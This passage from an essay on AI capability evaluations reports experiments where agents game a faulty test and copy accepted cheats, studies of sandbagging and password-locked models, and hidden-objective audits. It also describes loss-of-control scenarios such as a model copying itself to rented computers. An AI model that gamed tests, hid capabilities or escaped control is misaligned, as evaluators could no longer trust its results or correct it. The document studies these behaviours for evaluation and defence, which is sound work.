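Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Vaid showed them identical code under different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents could also learn a working method from the record, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A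 warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the code had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not all of this was copying, since 14% of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents kept to the rule despite the cheater.

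The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but did not pass easily to a new agent. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

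These experiments mainly measure how inclined agents are to cheat. Some agents cheated without seeing an example, so the model was already capable of it, but what agents saw in the record made them much more likely to cheat. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7%, which was accurate for that setting but far too low for a team. Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. If one agent finds a way to fool the scorer and the others copy it, the team's score will rise, and an evaluator who doesn't read the submissions may credit the gain to teamwork.

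## Tests designed to find unexpected channels

Evaluators can write a test for each channel they once overlooked, such as better tools, flattery or teams of agents that share their work, but those tests don't help with a channel nobody has thought of. Some other designs depend less on a list of known channels, or at least estimate how incomplete the list is.

### Starting from the harm

Most dangerous-capability evaluations measure how good a model is at a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. In an outcome-first test, evaluators start with a harm and look for anything that would be enough to cause it. They describe the outcome precisely enough to tell whether it has happened, set it as the goal, and let the model choose the method, as AISI did in the Zero Energy test.

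Tests for unexpected channels work best when every channel must leave the same trace or pass through the same point. Inspectors in Iraq could look for uranium enrichment by testing dust, because every enrichment method changes the uranium's composition. The NSA could look for bugs in the embassy's typewriters by comparing them with clean ones, because a bug has to add or change parts. Someone who steals an AI model over a network has to send out a very large amount of data, so a security team that limits outgoing data can obstruct methods of theft it has not imagined. The limit wouldn't stop a thief who carried the model out on a disk.

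Few companies plan their tests this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the published safety rules of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026) and found that only Meta and xAI described concretely how a harm could come about. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network. It then works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome and names abilities that would enable those scenarios. For the network takeover, its example is solving complex security puzzles as reliably as a professional. This last step returns to a known skill, and a model might take over a network without being good at puzzles.

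Some outcomes are too dangerous to test in full. Evaluators won't ask a model to make and release a pathogen, so they have to divide the route into steps and test harmless versions of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also divides the routes to extinction and the collapse of civilisation into steps, but without running any tests. It examines what would allow events to continue at each step and what could stop them, and it requires separate evidence for each one.

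Evaluators who work step by step can underestimate or overestimate risk. Blocking one step reduces the risk only from routes that use it. If evaluators find that a model can complete the first step, they may assume too quickly that it can complete the rest. A route with five independent steps, each with an even chance of success, works only about 3% of the time. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's process for adding new risks, by contrast, starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss harm that a less capable model could cause.

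### The pace of research at Anthropic

AI companies also watch for models that speed up AI research, since research could then advance faster than efforts to make the resulting systems safe. Evaluators have moved from testing models' research skills to measuring how much the models speed up research, partly because the skill tests stopped working.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on its tests of research tasks that the scores were no longer very informative. For its February risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the company's argument overlooked a channel, because AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. For example, a model that cannot replace a researcher may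 still let that researcher try far more ideas.

METR then got unusual access to the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main calculation. The team took a composite score that combines many tests and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the score had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.9. This method doesn't require anyone to know how AI helps with research, because any help that produces better models will make the score rise faster.

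| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times |

A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The scores come from tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for open-ended work. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

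METR used some of the same evidence to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its published risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures in the private report, METR put the speed-up at 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

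The difference matters because Anthropic had set a threshold for early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic's August sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it placed an uncertain estimate on one side of the threshold when the evidence could not settle which side was right.

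An outsider who tested only released models would have had trouble seeing the change of pace. Mowshowitz explains that those models' scores could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR could not tell from the outcome alone what had caused it. The team ruled out faster growth in computing power for training. It judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If research was going twice as fast, the 80% figure implies that it would have gone about 1.2 times as fast without AI. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on one. In informal polls, they said the best internal model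 made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that how fast people feel they are working is a poor measure of the company's progress.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

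### Rating the people who would respond

The harm a model does depends on who uses it and who tries to stop it, as well as on the abilities a test measures. If a model takes 15 hours to take over a company's network, it will probably succeed against a company that checks its security alerts once a day, but may fail against one that checks every hour. Marshall saw the same problem with armies, whose success also depends on the opponent.

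Companies seldom plan for changes outside their models, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies 10% or less for tracking such changes. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) covers the defenders' side of the comparison. Military planners use capability-based planning when they can't predict which war they will fight. They ask which capabilities would be useful in many different wars, rather than preparing for the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues ask which capabilities would be useful to governments across many different AI crises. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the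 computers shut down.

The team began with four kinds of crisis: people losing control of an AI system, or someone using AI to seize power, carry out a biological attack, or carry out a cyberattack. For each kind, it chose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the AI system, and whether the system acts without human approval. The team then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations for each kind of crisis, which produced a library of 28 scenarios.

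Choosing scenarios by combination makes it harder to list many versions of the same threat. Mengesha and colleagues note that when American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism. Britain instead put too much confidence in one forecast. Pandemic influenza topped its list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for spread by infected people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

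For each capability in each scenario, raters then decide whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. If it meets a need, they also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government then picks a rule, such as "useful in most scenarios and rarely harmful", and uses it to rank the capabilities.

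In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Nearly all of them would need preparation before a crisis. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI called for 12 of the 13 at once. If a government had all 12 and each had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 54%.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked high under most rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system already in use rose to 32%. The rankings therefore still depend on the rule, although the researchers hope a government could start on the widely useful capabilities before choosing a rule.

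The pilot is a demonstration, and the team says its rankings are tentative. Team members supplied the ratings themselves, imagined a generally competent government instead of examining a real one, and did not test any AI models. A net assessment would require both measuring what a given model can do and auditing a given government or company. Even then, the three features chosen for each kind of crisis would limit which scenarios the planners could find.

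### What two teams can estimate

Evaluators can also try to estimate how many channels they have missed. Two teams separately list every channel they can find by which a model might cause some harm. Suppose one team finds 12 channels, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists.

The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 channels, or 60%. If the teams worked independently and all channels were equally easy to find, the first team probably found about 60% of all the channels there are. Its 12 channels would then be 60% of the total, which gives

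12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different channels, so about 4 remain to be found. This estimate is sensitive to the number of channels the teams share. With lists of the same length but only 5 shared channels, the estimated total would be 24 and 7 would remain. With 7 shared, the total would be about 17 and 2 would remain. The teams can therefore get different estimates just by disagreeing about whether two descriptions refer to the same channel.

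Ecologists estimate the number of fish by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method since at least 1992, when Eick, Loader and colleagues applied it to faults that several reviewers had found in design documents (*Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*). In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with the real number of defects. They found that with too few inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

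These estimates are too low because some channels are harder to find than others, for everyone. Suppose there are 30 channels. Ten are familiar, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each one. Twenty are strange, and each team has a 15% chance of finding each one. On average, each team will find 12 channels, and the two teams will have between 8 and 9 in common, nearly all of them familiar. The formula then gives a total of about 17. Together, the teams will think they have missed one or two channels when they have missed more than 14. Channels that neither team could think of don't affect the calculation.

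The second team should therefore differ from the first in training and experience. A team of network engineers and a team of fraud investigators will share fewer blind spots than two teams of network engineers, or two teams that ask the same AI model for ideas. But if each team searches only its own speciality, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Choosing people for their conclusions introduces a different bias, which the Senate's reviewers criticized in Team B.

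The result is best treated as a minimum. If two teams both search the whole field and find few of the same channels, their lists are incomplete, but if their lists nearly match, the lists may be complete or the teams may think alike.

### Hiding a capability for evaluators to find

An organisation can test its evaluators by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations without the password often restored a model's full ability.

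Evaluators have a harder job when they don't know which models are hiding capabilities. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues divided researchers into two groups. One group prepared five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and the other couldn't reliably identify those. The underperforming models imitated weaker ones well enough to evade detection by tests based only on their answers. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing. An evaluator who treated every improvement as a sign of concealment would therefore have wrongly flagged some models.

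What evaluators find can depend on how much access they have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A concealed aim is different from a concealed capability, but outside evaluators looking for either often have no more access than the fourth team did.

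These exercises can estimate *cs*, the probability that the tests would find a capability if it existed, which evaluators need in order to interpret a negative result. Suppose that an independent group hides ten capabilities, using channels of its own choice, and the evaluators find six. That puts *cs* at about 60%. If the starting probability that a new model has the capability is 30%, a negative result then lowers it to about 15%. But with only ten trials, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would leave a final probability of between 24% and 5%.

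The group that hides the capabilities also has to think of the channels, so the exercise can't include one that nobody has thought of. A capability that researchers trained into a model may also be easier to bring out than one the model developed by itself. For both reasons, the figure will tend to overstate how well evaluators find capabilities.

### What companies promise

Stelling and colleagues also scored how fully each company's framework commits it to elicitation and to looking for new risks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

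| Commitment | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit what realistic attackers could | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Test at set intervals | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Allow for improvements made after the main training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Look for unknown kinds of risk | None above 10% | All 12 at 10% or less |
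| Have a process for spotting new risks after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | Nine at 10% or less |

OpenAI scored high because it described several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic promised to account for widely available ways of improving a model. Microsoft promised to test again at least every six months, partly to catch gains from better tools and further training. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

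The best companies thus did fairly well on elicitation, which raises sensitivity, but no company did well on searching for risks outside its own list, which would raise coverage. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, mentioned that testers might come across new risks, but no company described a process for finding them.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that searches widely but doesn't write it down would score badly, and a company can score well and then break its promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the published test results its framework called for. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 rules, which the company replaced in February 2026.

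### Watching what happens after release

Users try things that no evaluator would think of, and some users find new channels. After releasing an updated GPT-4o, OpenAI learned from its own monitoring and from users how badly the model flattered people. Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's has applied since January 2026 and the European Union's since 2 August 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027.

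A lack of incidents is another negative result, and its value depends on how likely an incident was to be noticed. If monitors would catch every case of some harm and they find none in a million conversations, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million, because at that rate a million conversations would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. If the monitors catch only one case in ten, the limit rises to 30 in a million. A company with a billion conversations could then have up to 30,000 harmful ones without knowing.

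Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. After finding the gap, the company took a less favourable view of its past chemical and biological risk. Because a filter that isn't working raises no alarms, companies could test theirs by regularly sending in harmless imitations of the requests they are meant to catch.

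Reports are also useful only if the people who receive them can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the new laws assume governments can work out what caused an incident and contain it, but their pilot suggests that few could do so without preparation. Reports also come after the harm, which may be acceptable for flattery or minor fraud, where a company can withdraw the model and apologise, but not for an engineered disease. For harms of that size, evaluators can use only near misses and small early cases, which people have less reason to report.

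### What wider testing costs

Every added test can raise a false alarm. Suppose evaluators test 16 channels, and each test wrongly flags 2% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, a harmless model has a 28% chance of failing at least one test, so about 190 of 700 harmless models would be flagged. These false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads to a second, more careful test, but very expensive if it stops a release.

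Careful tests need time from people who are in short supply. Mengesha and colleagues stopped at 13 of their 65 capabilities because they ran out of hours. Rating all 65 against their 28 scenarios would have taken 1,820 judgements from each rater. AI models could do some of the rating, but someone would first have to compare their judgements with experts'. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than many companies would wait before releasing a model.

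An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running more attempts on a familiar channel and taking a first look at a neglected one. More attempts on the familiar channel are easy to plan and give a precise figure. A first look at a neglected channel may find nothing, but when few channels have been tested, it can change the estimate more. It makes sense to spend more on neglected channels when the harm would be large and hard to reverse, and less when monitoring could catch it early.

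Tests won't find every channel, whatever the budget, so some of the money is better spent on protections that work against any channel. Embassy staff who talked through headsets, for example, were safer from microphones of any design. Limiting outgoing data is another such protection. So is naming a lead government agency for each kind of crisis in advance, which Mengesha and colleagues recommend and which costs little.

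### Saying what was not tested

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist by training, suggests that readers ask what the researchers measured in an AI evaluation and what claims that supports, as they would for a laboratory experiment. She compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it out of four cities. Both show some knowledge of geography, but they are different kinds of evidence. Similarly, a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol may or may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed.

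A report can make this plain by listing the channels its evaluators left out beside those they tested. An entry for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Way of attacking a company network | What the evaluators did | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with standard tools | 100 tasks, ten attempts each, up to 50 million tokens | Results with larger budgets |
| One agent against active defenders | Five trials, no successes | Whether a success rate below about 45% exists |
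| Ten agents sharing notes | Nothing | Any effect of teamwork |
| A person with the model's help | Nothing | How much it helps a novice or an expert |
| Other channels | Two teams searched separately | At least four channels, by their estimate |

The 45% in the second row comes from the small number of trials. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Without that figure, many readers would take "no successes" to mean that the model can't do the task.

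Some evaluators already publish part of this. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR's later assessment of the pace of research included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

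Readers also need to know who could change the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from the company's internal report, that their review was fairly light, and that Anthropic could veto it or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Stelling and colleagues checked the 12 frameworks for a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference and found none.
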